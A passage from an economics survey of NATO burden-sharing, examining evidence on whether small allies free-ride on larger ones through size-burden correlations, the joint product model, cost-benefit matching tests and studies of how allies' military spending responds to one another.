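| 2022 | – | – | – | −0.09 |

Only the figures for 1960, 1964 and 2012 are significant at the 5% level, and this depends on the kind of test used. Olson and Zeckhauser tested only for a positive correlation. The later yearly series use a test for correlation in either direction, which makes the 5% level harder to reach. Under that stricter test, the original correlation of 0.490 would not be significant, with a probability of about 7.5%. Under Olson and Zeckhauser's test, Zoroğlu's results for 2011 to 2015 would all have probabilities of about 5% or below, which is closer to Kim and Sandler's conclusion.

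Statistical significance also depends on the number of allies. A correlation of 0.39 is significant among 27 countries but would not have been among 14. As NATO grows, a weaker correlation can therefore reach significance and be mistaken for stronger evidence.

The table also shows how much the answer depends on the data. For 2009, Sandler and Shimizu report −0.02 and Zoroğlu reports 0.23, although both relied largely on World Bank figures, from 2011 and 2024 respectively. Changes of 0.1 or 0.2 from one year to the next therefore probably mean little.

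### Long borders and the American share

Large countries tend to have long borders, which take more troops to guard regardless of who their allies are. Sandler and Murdoch therefore also calculated the correlation while holding constant both income per head and the length of each ally's exposed borders, as did Zoroğlu. When only income per head is held constant, the correlation is significant at the looser 10% level in every year but one from 2004 to 2017. When border length is also held constant, it is not significant in any year from 1993 to 2022.

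The adjustment for exposed borders may remove too much, so this result may not refute the exploitation hypothesis, even though it appears to. Exposed borders include coastlines, so Canada's empty Arctic shore counts as a frontier to defend. Olson and Zeckhauser's idea of size also included having long frontiers to defend, so holding borders constant removes part of what they meant by size.

Comparing ranks has its own drawback, because it ignores the size of the gaps between allies. Between 1999 and 2009, the American share of all members' military spending rose from 55.5% to 67%, yet Sandler and Shimizu's correlation fell from 0.14 to −0.02, as if burdens were evening out. This increase barely affected the correlation because the United States already had the third-highest burden in 1999 and could climb only two places, however much it spent. Each ally also counts equally, so the order of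 a dozen small countries affects the result more than the gap between the United States and everybody else.

### What a share of GDP leaves out

Some of what allies contribute never appears in their defence burdens, as Jakobsen, in *Is European NATO really free-riding?*, shows in detail.

Conscription is the clearest case of a defence burden that budgets understate. Suppose a young man could earn €2,000 a month in a civilian job and the army pays him €500. His country gives up €2,000 worth of work, but only €500 appears in its defence budget. Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Norway and Turkey kept conscription throughout 1989–2016, while most other European members abolished it. Four of those five are small, so counting conscripts' lost earnings would raise some small allies' measured burdens and might weaken the correlation between size and burden.

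Countries that host American bases give up land and some freedom of action, and they often pay part of the cost of the bases. Jakobsen cites an estimate that Italy covered 60% of the cost of its American bases and Spain 45%. Even if a defence budget includes those payments, it doesn't measure the loss of control.

Defence budgets are also a poor measure of how much danger each ally accepts. In Afghanistan, Canada and Denmark had the most casualties relative to the troops they sent. Germany, France, Italy and Spain were less willing to put their troops in the most dangerous areas, and many governments attached "caveats", national rules that limited where their soldiers could go and whether they could fight. Greece armed mainly against Turkey, another member, and contributed very modestly to NATO's peacekeeping missions, yet it ranked above Denmark on the standard measure, defence spending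 as a share of GDP. Sandler and Shimizu's figures for 2009 are 4.03% for Greece and 1.40% for Denmark.

Jakobsen also uses the World Values Survey to look at whether people say they would fight for their country. In 1990 about 91% of Norwegians and 89% of Danes who gave an answer said yes, against 46% of Germans and 31% of Italians. By this measure, some small allies look more committed than large ones, although only 39% of Belgians said yes. But people can tell an interviewer they would fight without having to do it, and memories of the Second World War may explain the German and Italian answers better than reliance on allies does. The share of Americans who said yes fell by 19 percentage points between the first and last survey waves Jakobsen used, and ended below the average for NATO's European members.

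Spending still has some use as a measure. An article in War on the Rocks argues that it correlates strongly with any meaningful measure of military capability. That can be true across the alliance even if Greece and Denmark are exceptions. A RAND Corporation index, summarised by Zoroğlu, combines dozens of measures of money, personnel and military activity. RAND found that some allies that met the 2% guideline contributed relatively little to operations, while others below it contributed a good deal.

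European governments have often pointed to their peacekeeping and foreign aid as well. Hartley and Sandler's *NATO Burden-Sharing* (1999) reviewed a range of such civil and military measures and averaged the allies' ranks on several of them. Sandler and Murdoch rejected this averaging a year later because it gives a small peacekeeping bill the same weight as an entire defence budget. They instead added up each ally's spending on defence, peacekeeping and aid and divided the total by its GDP. For 1994 to 1997, this hardly changed the correlation between burden and size.

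For 2010, Sandler and Shimizu found a correlation of 0.54 between GDP and a broader burden that included aid, twice the figure for military spending alone. Rich members such as Germany and Canada gave a good deal of aid, while the newer, poorer members gave little and were also cutting their defence budgets.

### Why a correlation cannot show free-riding

The main difficulty is that a correlation between size and burden does not show what any country would have spent without allies, even if burdens were measured perfectly.

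Olson and Zeckhauser admitted in a footnote that, even without an alliance, a large country might spend a larger share of its income on defence than a small one if demand for defence grows faster than income. Suppose that, without an alliance, a country with an income of 100 would spend 2 on defence, or 2%, and one with an income of 1,000 would spend 50, or 5%. If they sign a treaty but neither relies on it, and their spending stays the same, the larger ally carries the heavier burden even though neither is free-riding.

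Free-riding can also occur without any correlation between allies' size and their defence burdens. If every member halves its budget because it trusts the others to protect it, the ranking of burdens doesn't change, so a correlation of zero stays zero.

Differences in threat and ambition could also produce the pattern. Jakobsen notes that the average burden of NATO's European members fell from 2.68% at the end of the Cold War to 1.46% in 2016. Jakobsen cites the political scientist Fettweis, who saw the fall as a sensible response to the disappearance of the Soviet threat. These governments might have made the same cuts without American protection. The United States, the largest ally, would have carried a heavy burden anyway because of its commitments elsewhere.

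Olson and Zeckhauser answered those who blamed low spending on pacifist opinion by arguing that pacifism and neutrality appeal more to people in a small country because they know that even large sacrifices on their part will barely affect the balance of power. That may well be true, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any low budget in a small country, whatever the voters' reasons.

Countries outside the alliance offer a rough comparison. Sandler and Murdoch's enlargement exercise also covered Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland, which were all neutral in 1998 and spent about the same share of GDP on defence as NATO's small members. If membership had led small countries to neglect their forces, we would expect the neutrals to have spent more.

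NATO may have protected the neutrals too, which weakens the comparison. An army marching on Switzerland from the east would probably have had to face NATO, and Olson and Zeckhauser had pointed out that a country protected this way might do best to stay out of the alliance and save the money. On that view, the neutrals spent as little as small members because they were also free-riding.

A more direct test examines how each ally's spending responds when the others change theirs. Kim and Sandler (2024) did this in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, using combined spending on defence, peacekeeping and aid, and found that allies spent less when the others spent more.

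## Why would a small ally pay for its own forces anyway?

Portugal had to pay for its colonial war in Angola itself, however much the United States spent on deterring the Soviet Union, because no ally would fight that war for it.

In 1967 Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou added private benefits to Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. Todd Sandler developed the idea from 1977 onwards, partly with John Forbes and James Murdoch. In their joint product model, one military budget produces several outputs, some of which all allies share and some of which benefit only the country that pays.

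### What one budget buys

Sandler and Murdoch distinguish deterrence, protection and benefits specific to one ally. Deterrence is the public good of the original theory. Protection means limiting the damage if an enemy attacks anyway. It comes mainly from conventional (non-nuclear) forces along the border, which help an ally only if they are close enough to defend it. Examples of spending for benefits specific to one ally are Britain's campaign against terrorism in Northern Ireland, its garrison in the Falkland Islands 12,000 km away, and the forces that Greece and Turkey built up over Cyprus.

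Protection thins as an army spreads over more territory. If 1,000 soldiers guard 100 km of border and the alliance admits a country that adds 50 km and no soldiers, the number guarding each kilometre falls from ten to fewer than seven. The protection from a long-range missile doesn't thin in this way, because the alliance can use it to threaten retaliation for an attack on any of fifteen countries as easily as on one.

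A new member can also save the alliance money by shortening the total border its members have to guard. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, each of which pays 1 to guard each of its sides. Separately they pay a total of 12. As allies they pay 8, because they no longer guard the two borders between them, which had been guarded from both sides. The middle country has the most bargaining power over how the savings are divided, because the other two share no border and would save nothing without it.

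With these outputs, a country's wellbeing depends on four things:

U(x, g, g + tD, g + D)

Here x is what the country has left after paying for defence, g is its own military spending, D is its allies' spending, and t is the fraction of the allies' protection that reaches it. The term g on its own represents private benefits, g + tD represents protection, and g + D represents deterrence. The value of t may be close to 1 for a country surrounded by well-armed allies and close to 0 for an exposed country far from its allies' troops, in which case protection is almost a private good.

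### How private benefits reduce free-riding

The effect is easiest to see if we leave out protection, the intermediate case, and extend the formula from the earlier example:

x^(1−a) · (g^s · G^(1−s))^a

As before, G is the alliance's total defence and a is the weight the country puts on defence. The new term, s, is the share of that weight that falls on private benefits. Setting s to 0 gives the pure public-good model. A country without allies spends the fraction a of its income on defence whatever s is, because its own forces are then its only defence. If it spends less when it joins an alliance, the reduction is free-riding.

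The table uses the same two allies, with incomes of 100 and 80 and a weight of 0.4 on defence.

| Private share of defence's value | Larger country pays | Smaller country pays | Larger country's burden | Smaller country's burden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.5 | 12.5 | 32.5% | 15.6% | 45.0 |
| 25% | 31.7 | 21.6 | 31.7% | 27.0% | 53.3 |
| 50% | 34.4 | 25.8 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 60.2 |
| 75% | 37.2 | 29.1 | 37.2% | 36.4% | 66.4 |
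| 100% | 40.0 | 32.0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 72.0 |

The smaller country would spend 32 without an ally. With one, it spends 19.5 less if defence is a pure public good, but only 10.4 less if a quarter of the value is private. That private share also narrows the gap between the two countries' burdens from about 17 percentage points to less than 5. Under-provision shrinks too, because the pair's total spending rises while the best total stays at 72 in every row.

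Other allies' forces can't replace the private part of the value a country gets from its own forces, so even the smallest member spends something on defence. An ally too small to affect the alliance's total spends a × s / (1 − a + a × s) of its income, where s is the private share. With a at 0.09, the pure model wrongly predicted that only the United States would have armed forces. With the same a, a very small ally spends 2.4% of its income if a quarter of the value is private, and 4.7% if half is. Denmark's burden of 3.3% in 1964 would fit a private share of about a third, and Luxembourg's 1.7% would fit about a sixth.

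### Why NATO's change of strategy in 1967 mattered

In 1954 NATO's council approved a directive, MC 48, that allowed the alliance to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had far stronger conventional forces, so NATO relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. The threat was believable because the United States could have destroyed much of the Soviet nuclear force by striking first. American soldiers and their families in West Germany, Britain and Italy also made it hard for the United States to stay out of an attack on those countries. Under this strategy, NATO's defence was close to a pure public good, and a small ally's own battalions added little to it.

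The Soviet government built up its nuclear forces after it had to back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. As the American advantage shrank, a threat to start a nuclear war over any incursion became harder to believe. In 1967 NATO adopted the strategy of flexible response in a new directive, MC 14/3. The allies would meet an attack with proportionate force and escalate only if they had to, which required conventional troops in place from the start.

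Under the old strategy, allied forces had been substitutes, since an extra American bomber reduced Belgium's need for forces of its own. Under the new strategy they became complements, meaning each ally's forces were more useful when the others' were there. American reinforcements, for example, were more useful if Belgian troops could hold a line until they arrived. An ally that let its army run down also risked becoming the weak point where the enemy would attack.

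The joint product model therefore predicts that after 1967 small allies would pay for more of their own defence and the link between an ally's size and its defence burden would weaken. The link did weaken, but the change began in 1961, six years before the allies adopted MC 14/3. Governments may have begun preparing for the new strategy earlier. That explanation needs independent evidence of when the strategy changed in practice, because otherwise the model's supporters could pick whichever date fits.

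Sandler and Murdoch thought that defence became somewhat more of a public good again in the 1980s. The United States, Britain and France modernised their nuclear forces. In 1984 NATO also adopted plans to hit the enemy's rear forces with precision weapons, so it mattered a little less where each ally's troops stood along the front.

### Missions abroad and the return of territorial defence

After the Soviet collapse, NATO turned to crises outside its members' territory and sent peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1995 and Kosovo in 1999. Sandler and Murdoch expected these missions to revive free-riding, because peace in the Balkans benefits every European country whether or not it sends troops. Many allies also lacked the means to contribute much. Only the four largest were investing heavily in moving forces over long distances, and American aircraft flew most of the bombing missions against Serbia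 in 1999. Sandler and Shimizu found a similar divide in military research. In 2009 the United States spent $79 billion on it, France €3.7 billion and Germany €1.1 billion.

The same kind of mission can also be a largely private good. Sandler and Forbes took this view in 1980, according to Rowlands's (2015) literature review for Canada's defence department, *Budget Restraint and Military Expenditures in NATO Countries*. Some allies have much more at stake in a particular crisis than others, and troops in one country can't keep the peace in another. On this view, missions abroad should lead to less free-riding.

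Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 made the defence of members' own territory urgent again. Holding a border spreads an army thin, and troops in Estonia do little to protect Portugal. The joint product model therefore seems to imply that exposed allies will pay more for their own defence, whatever their size. But Kim and Sandler argued in 2020 that Russian nationalism, terrorism and civil conflicts were likely to make NATO's defence more of a public good.

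Both expectations are reasonable. A more aggressive Russia makes American nuclear deterrence more valuable to all the allies and also makes a brigade in Estonia more valuable to Estonia. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger without some way of measuring both.

### Do allies pay for what they get?

If most of the benefits of defence are private, each ally has to pay for what it gets, so its share of the alliance's costs should be close to its share of the benefits. Sandler and Forbes devised a test of this in 1980. Nobody can observe the benefits directly, so they measured what the forces protect, averaging each ally's shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders (coasts and frontiers with non-members). By this measure, the Netherlands received 1.54% of the benefits in 1990 and paid 1.47% of the costs, while France received 6.39% and paid 8.45%, according to Sandler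 and Murdoch.

Researchers then use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the gaps between costs and benefits lean one way. Zoroğlu illustrates it with five imaginary countries, whose cost shares differ from their benefit shares by 3, −1.5, 0, 3 and −2.5 percentage points. The zero is dropped and the other gaps are ranked by size, ignoring their signs. The gap of 1.5 ranks first and the gap of 2.5 second, while the two gaps of 3 tie for third and fourth, so each gets a rank of 3.5. The ranks add up to 7 for the countries that overpay (the positive gaps) and 3 for those that underpay. The smaller sum, 3, is the test statistic. If it is very small for the number of countries, nearly all of the rank total comes from one group, and researchers take this as evidence of a mismatch between costs and benefits.

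The table compares the results with the model's predictions. The findings come from Sandler and Forbes for 1960; Sandler and Jyoti Khanna for 1965 to 1985; Sandler and Murdoch for 1988 to 1998; Sandler and Shimizu for 1999 to 2010; and Zoroğlu for the years since. "Mismatch" means the test rejected a match at the 5% level.

| Years | NATO's strategy | Predicted relation of costs to benefits | Test results |
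|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–66 | Massive nuclear retaliation | Poor match | Mismatch in 1960, none in 1965 |
| 1967–80 | Flexible response | Better match | No mismatch in 1970, 1975 or 1980 |
| 1981–90 | Flexible response, with stronger nuclear forces | Somewhat worse match | Mismatch in 1985, none in 1988–90 |
| 1991–2002 | Crisis management | Worse match, after a delay | No mismatch in any year |
| 2003–13 | Crisis management, with more distant missions and more members | Poor match | Mismatch in every year |
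| 2014–22 | Territorial defence again | Disputed | Mismatch in every year |

Most of these results agree with the predictions, most strikingly the mismatch in 1985, at the height of President Reagan's military build-up. The 1965 result does not fit, because NATO still relied on massive retaliation then. Olson and Zeckhauser also found that large allies carried heavier burdens in figures from only a year earlier.

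The test has two weaknesses that make its agreement with the model less convincing. With only fifteen or so countries, it can easily miss a real mismatch between costs and benefits. It also ranks the gaps between countries' cost and benefit shares, so it ignores how much larger the biggest gaps are than the rest. In 1999, by one of Sandler and Shimizu's measures, the United States paid 55.5% of the costs and received 25.7% of the benefits, while Canada paid 2.0% and received 17.3%. The test still found no mismatch, because the American gap of 30 points counted for only one rank more than the Canadian gap of 15.

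Canada's very large share of the benefits comes from its coastline. As Rowlands observes, this makes Canada look like by far the largest free-rider in NATO, although Canadian troops spent decades defending Europe and European troops did not defend Canada. An invasion of Canada by sea was also a much smaller danger than a land attack in Europe. The economist Binyam Solomon argued in 2004 that the earlier findings depended heavily on counting coastlines and including Canada.

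Even a perfect match between each ally's share of the costs and its share of the benefits would not prove that the benefits are private. If every government spent 2% of GDP on defence merely because the others did, each would pay a share of the costs equal to its share of GDP. Costs would then roughly match benefits even if defence were a pure public good.

Zoroğlu and Oerther, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, repeat the test for NATO's European members alone from 1993 to 2022, which removes both Canada's coastline and the huge American budget. With the usual three measures of benefit, the mismatch is significant only in 2005, from 2014 to 2017 and in 2019, and only at the looser 10% level. When they replace exposed borders with a country's distance from Russia, in three broad categories, they find a mismatch at the 10% level in almost every year from 2004, but when they use the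 length of its border with Russia instead, they find none in any year.

Zoroğlu and Oerther favour the measure based on borders with Russia because it matches spending best, which makes it unsuitable for testing whether spending matches benefits. It also gives odd results for the 1990s. Norway was the only member that bordered Russia until Poland joined in 1999, so the measure assigned it more than a third of all the benefits of European defence. The test still found no mismatch between spending and benefits.

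The same chapter contains a simpler and more informative comparison, between the largest European allies' share of spending and their estimated share of the benefits. Britain, France and Germany paid 65.6% of European members' military spending in 1993 and 54.1% in 2022. Their share of the benefits, on a measure that combines all the indicators of danger, was 41.6% in 1993 and 32.8% in 2022. The three countries thus paid well above their estimated share throughout, though how far above depends on the measure.

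### Can the joint product model be wrong?

The joint product model explains small allies' armies by adding a quantity that nobody has measured, the share of defence that is private. In the worked example with a weight of 0.09, some private share between 0 and 1 will match any burden a tiny ally might carry, up to 9%. An analyst can therefore attribute a low burden to defence being mostly a public good, or a high one to its being mostly private. The analyst can also choose how to measure benefits, and that choice can change the result. When Sandler and Shimizu added attacks on an ally's citizens by international terrorists as a fourth measure, the mismatch at the 5% level began in 2004 instead of 2003.

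Rival theories can also explain the same figures, and the data often can't show which is right. Rowlands lists studies that attribute unequal burdens to norms of fairness, the role of a dominant power, the politics of national parliaments or each country's own circumstances.

The best defence of the model is that it predicts changes, even if it can't predict levels. Even without knowing the exact private share, we can say that it should rise when NATO moves from nuclear retaliation to conventional defence. Sandler and Murdoch also made forecasts in 2000. They expected missions abroad to weaken the match between costs and benefits, and the match broke down in 2003. Using figures for 1998, they calculated that it would survive if Slovenia, Slovakia and Romania joined, but not if the three Baltic states did as well. All six were members by 2004, and the mismatch has lasted since.

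Sandler and Murdoch's forecasts have a respectable but imperfect record. Enlargement can't have started the mismatch, which appeared a year before the new members joined, while American spending was rising after the attacks of September 2001. The stronger correlation they forecast between size and burden did appear, but the simple correlation became clear only in 2011 and had faded by 2018. With income per head held constant, it was already significant in 2004. They even thought the Baltic states were unlikely to be admitted, because countries that shared so little border with other members would save the alliance hardly any money on defence.

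A test is stronger evidence when its data played no part in building the model. *Each Man For Himself?* (2012) used the Quintuple Alliance, a pact of five powers from long before the nuclear age, and found that the joint product model fitted its members' contributions better than the pure public-good model did. The theory predicts this for an alliance without nuclear deterrence. The study gives a somewhat different reason, which is that allies in most conventional alliances can't fully trust one another's promises and have quarrels of their own, so there is little to free-ride on.

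Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, use a similar point to object to the joint product model. They argue that the type of weapon matters less than whether the allies' interests are aligned. Protective weapons may even make a promise to defend others more credible. If the United States had a missile shield, it would risk less by going to war for Denmark, so the shield would help protect Denmark too. But an American nuclear arsenal doesn't protect Denmark if the Americans don't care what happens to Denmark. Gates and Terasawa (2003), in *Reconsidering publicness in alliance defence expenditures*, had reached a similar conclusion. In their economic model, defence spending benefits all allies only if they share interests and are committed to one another.

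This objection is convincing about whether a large ally can exclude a small one from its protection, but it doesn't answer the problem of thinning. Shared interests make an ally willing to help, yet its troops still have to be within reach. However closely American and Norwegian interests agree, a brigade in Norway can't defend Turkey at the same time.

A small country also has reason to pay for its own forces if it doubts that its allies will help. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that free-riding is less common than scholars assume, partly because states often break their promises to allies and a government takes a grave risk if it entrusts its defence to others. In the formula, a country that expects its allies to come only half the time would count about half of D as its own protection, so it would have less to free-ride on, even if every weapon in the alliance were a nuclear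 missile.

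## Do small allies spend less when a large ally spends more?

Comparing defence burdens can't show whether Denmark relied on the United States or only wanted little defence, because either could explain the same figures. Economists call this an identification problem. Plümper and Neumayer point out that the two countries have very different interests. The United States has troops in 150 countries and about 80% of the world's aircraft carriers, while Denmark has no strategic interests beyond the North Atlantic and north-west Europe.

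Researchers can test for free-riding by looking at how spending changes over time. If an ally free-rides, it should buy less defence than it otherwise would when a larger ally buys more. Worldwide ambitions keep American spending high every year, but they don't explain why Denmark would cut its budget in years when the United States raised its own. Researchers can therefore estimate each country's reaction function, which shows how its spending responds to its allies' spending, and see whether it slopes downwards. The economists George and Sandler (2021), in *EU Demand for Defense, 1990–2019*, describe this test as easy to carry out.

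The results are harder to interpret, because allies usually fear the same enemy. In the example of two countries with incomes of 100 and 80 and a weight of 0.4 on defence, the larger spends 32.5 and the smaller 12.5. If a hostile power rearms and the weight rises to 0.5 in both, the larger spends 40 and the smaller 20. The smaller country is still leaving half of its defence to its ally, since it would spend 40 if it stood alone. But its budget has risen by 60%, against 23% for its ally, so it seems to be doing more than its part.

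Two allies can also look as if they are matching each other's defence budgets when their economies boom in the same years. Runje and Kotarski (2026), in *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future*, found that allies' military spending between 1990 and 2019 rose as their economies grew.

### Responses to American and Soviet spending

Plümper and Neumayer tried to account for the common threat by estimating how allies responded to both superpowers' military spending. They followed twelve allies from 1956 to 1988, leaving out Iceland, Luxembourg (for which they had no data) and Spain (which joined only in 1982). For each ally, they estimated how much faster its military spending grew, after inflation, for each extra percentage point of growth in American spending. They also estimated its response to growth in Soviet spending, which they set to zero in years when it did not exceed American growth.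 They allowed for economic growth, armed conflicts and each ally's initial defence burden, among other things.

A response of 1 means that an ally matches the superpower's growth rate. Plümper and Neumayer add the two responses and call an ally a free-rider if the sum is below 1. An ally can reach 1 by matching American growth, by matching Soviet growth whenever it outpaces American growth, or by doing some of each.

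| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
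| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| United Kingdom | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

By this definition every ally except Portugal was a free-rider. A dictatorship ruled Portugal for most of the period, and Plümper and Neumayer report that the country would also count as a free-rider if they used only its democratic years. West Germany is a doubtful case because its sum rises to 1.34 when they leave out 1965–73, the main years of the Vietnam War.

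Smaller allies did not free-ride more than larger ones. The correlation between the size of an ally's economy and its degree of free-riding was 0.10, or −0.12 without Portugal, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. Location mattered more. With Portugal left out, free-riding was weaker among allies that bordered a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or lay within 150 miles of one by sea (a correlation of −0.72). Allies whose capitals were further from Moscow also tended to free-ride more.

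Unlike the exploitation hypothesis, the joint product model can explain this pattern, because an exposed country gets more private benefit from its own troops. But Turkey's sum is among the lowest in the table, even though it bordered both the Soviet Union and Bulgaria.

The figures for individual countries are less reliable than the finding about the group. Denmark's response to American growth is −0.06 for the whole period, −0.44 without 1965–73 and 0.08 without 1980–88. Britain's response of −0.30 to Soviet growth is odd, because it implies that British spending grew more slowly when the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. Free-riding on the United States is a poor explanation, since American spending was lagging then. When Plümper and Neumayer leave out 1965–73, the British figure becomes 0.05. Britain gave up most of its bases in Asia and the Persian Gulf in those years, probably more because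 its empire was ending than because of its allies' budgets.

The threshold of 1 is the weakest part of the method. Plümper and Neumayer defend it as plausible but don't claim it is the only correct one. A government that ignored both superpowers would have a sum of 0 and count as a free-rider, even if it would have spent the same without allies. In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, a country that relies on American forces cuts its own spending when American spending rises, so the natural dividing line for the response to American spending is 0. Eight of the twelve allies are below 0, but only Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Turkey are significantly so. Canada and Portugal are significantly above it.

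Adding an ally's responses to American and Soviet spending also gives the same score to very different policies. Suppose that American spending grows by 2% and Soviet spending by 5%. An ally that matches only American growth raises its budget by 2%, while one that matches only Soviet growth raises its budget by 5%. Both score 1, because each responds one-for-one to one country and not at all to the other.

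Growth rates also don't reflect where each country started. Britain has the lowest sum in the table, yet it had the third-highest defence burden in NATO in 1964. A country that starts with a large army and lets it grow slowly can look like a worse free-rider than one that starts with a small army and expands it quickly. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that this could distort their ranking.

Even where the responses are negative, they are far smaller than the pure public-good model predicts. In 1964 a 1% increase in American military spending came to about $510 million, twice Denmark's entire military budget. If the Danes had regarded American forces as a perfect substitute for their own, that increase would have given them reason to disband their army. A response of −0.06 would have meant a Danish cut of about $150,000.

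### Substitutes and complements

In 1990 the political scientist Glenn Palmer compared the simple theory with a model in which allies bargain over their contributions year after year. In the simple theory, each ally takes the others' spending as given, so a small ally cuts its budget when the United States spends more. In the bargaining model, the small ally raises its budget too, though perhaps by proportionally less.

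Palmer divided the other allies into groups of larger and smaller countries and estimated how their defence burdens responded to the American one. Both groups raised their burdens when the American burden rose, but by less than one for one, and the larger allies responded more. Plümper and Neumayer object that Palmer left out Soviet spending, so some of the apparent response to the United States may have been a response to the Soviet Union.

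In their 1994 study of the years 1950 to 1986, John Oneal and Paul Diehl included Soviet spending and found that NATO's smaller economies responded to it less than the larger ones did. This is hard to reconcile with Plümper and Neumayer's figures, in which Norway and Denmark responded strongly to growth in Soviet spending and Britain and France did not.

According to lecture slides from the University of Warwick, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler showed in 1984 that the non-nuclear allies tended to spend more when the nuclear powers did, a sign of complementarity. After 1974, spending by the allies other than the United States also moved more closely together. The lecturer takes this to mean that they were treating one another more as rivals than as allies. That is believable of Greece and Turkey, which came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, but Belgium and the Netherlands seem more likely to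 have been reacting to the same Soviet forces.

Allies' military spending also moved together before the First World War. Conybeare and Sandler (1990), in *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880-1914*, applied the joint product model to yearly figures for the two blocs, one built around Britain, France and Russia and the other around Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. They found several cases of free-riding, but countries generally treated their allies' military efforts more as complements than as substitutes, as the model predicts for alliances without nuclear weapons. However, the period ended in an arms race, which gave every member a reason to spend more whatever its partners did. Britain also did not settle its colonial disputes with France until 1904 or with Russia until 1907, so if their spending rose together before then, it may have been because they were still rivals.

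Recent studies of NATO that measure spending in money have mostly found substitution. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, estimated how each ally's spending depended on the others'. One version of their model counts the spending of neighbouring allies and the United States, and another gives each ally less weight the further away it is. Allies spent less when others spent more, both over the whole period and in the shorter periods starting in 1991 and 1999.

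When George and Sandler extended the data back to 1960 and 1950, they found that distance between allies mattered only after 1974. This makes sense if troops have to be nearby to help but nuclear missiles don't. The timing is less clear. NATO adopted flexible response in 1967, but George and Sandler date the change of strategy to 1975. A new strategy may take years to affect budgets.

George and Sandler's 2018 study shows the direction of the response more clearly than its size. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimated the size using data on 27 allies between 1975 and 2021. Because military budgets usually change slowly, their model includes each ally's spending in the previous year. They found that if all the other allies raise their spending by 1%, the average ally cuts its own by about 0.016% in the same year. In models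 that leave out the previous year's spending, the estimated cut is 0.046%.

The effect builds up over time. If the others keep their spending 1% higher, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis estimate that the average ally's cut reaches between 0.21% and 0.31% over fifteen years, depending on which years of data they use. By these estimates, a lasting 10% increase by everybody else would lead a country with a €10 billion budget to spend roughly €200 million to €300 million less. This is free-riding, but it would offset only a small part of the increase.

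A small error in estimating how much of a budget change carries over to the next year can double the long-run figure. In a rough calculation that ignores feedback between allies, a first-year cut of 0.016% eventually grows to 0.16% if 90% carries over each year, and to 0.32% if 95% does.

Kuokštytė and Kuokštis also give nearby allies more weight, so their main model reflects Belgium's response to the Netherlands more than its response to the United States. They checked whether this weighting affected their results by giving American spending the same weight as that of each country's nearest ally, and then by removing the United States. Their main findings held in both cases.

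Free-riding may also be easier in some parts of a military budget than in others. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, found that free-riding from 1991 to 2022 was strongest in equipment spending, weaker in operations and maintenance, and weakest in personnel. An ally's fighter jets may substitute for a country's own better than its soldiers do. But new equipment is also easier to postpone than wages, so a government short of money might cut it first even without allies to rely on.

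Palaios, Triantafillou and Zombanakis (2023), in *Net spills among NATO allies*, also looked at equipment spending in seven countries from 1971 to 2022. They estimated how far unexpected changes in one country's spending account for later changes in the others'. On this measure, the northern European members (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands) tended to be net contributors to the alliance and the southern ones (Italy, Greece and Turkey) net receivers. They also found that members contributed actively only during crises.

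This method is a poor guide to free-riding because it measures how strongly countries' budgets are connected, not whether one rises or falls in response to another. If a German increase leads Italy to cut its budget, Germany's influence on Italy counts as much as if Italy had matched the increase. Budgets may also move together during a crisis simply because the same event alarms all seven governments.

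### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement is over what "free-riding" means. Kuokštytė observes in *Transatlantic security as a political economic challenge* that defence economists have no agreed definition. Some apply the term to allies that spend less than an agreed share of GDP on defence, and others to allies that cut their spending when other allies raise theirs.

Even researchers who all study how small allies respond can reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. The table shows five ways a small ally might respond when a large ally raises its military spending by 10%. It compares a test of whether the small ally cuts its own spending with a test of whether it matches the increase in full.

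| What the small ally does | Change in its spending | Free-rider if the test looks for a cut? | Free-rider if the test requires a full match? | Does it rely on its ally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the new forces replace some of its own | −2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would have added 10% alone, but leaves part of this to its ally | +4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores its ally and sees no new danger | 0% | No | Yes | No |
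| Fears a common enemy and trusts only its own forces | +10% | No | No | No |
| Fears a common enemy and would have added 20% alone | +10% | No | No | Yes |

Both tests misjudge the last country, which is free-riding even though it matches its ally exactly. A researcher with a perfect measure of the common danger could subtract its effect and find the missing 10%. Soviet military spending is a rough substitute, because estimates of it were uncertain and an event such as the invasion of Afghanistan could frighten governments before any change appeared in Soviet budgets.

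Whether spending is measured in money or as a share of GDP also affects the answer. George and Sandler (2021) measured it in money and found free-riding among European Union members with all seven of the ways they weighted other countries' spending. The effect was particularly strong after 2007. Xiaoxin and Bo measured spending as a share of GDP in European countries from 2000 to 2018 and found that countries' shares rose together.

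*EU Demand for Defense, 1990–2019* suggests that burdens may rise together because they are converging on a common level, such as NATO's 2% guideline. Burdens can also move together, as if countries were following one another, when no government has changed its budget. If a recession shrinks every economy by 5% and military spending stays the same, every burden of 2% of GDP becomes 2.1%.

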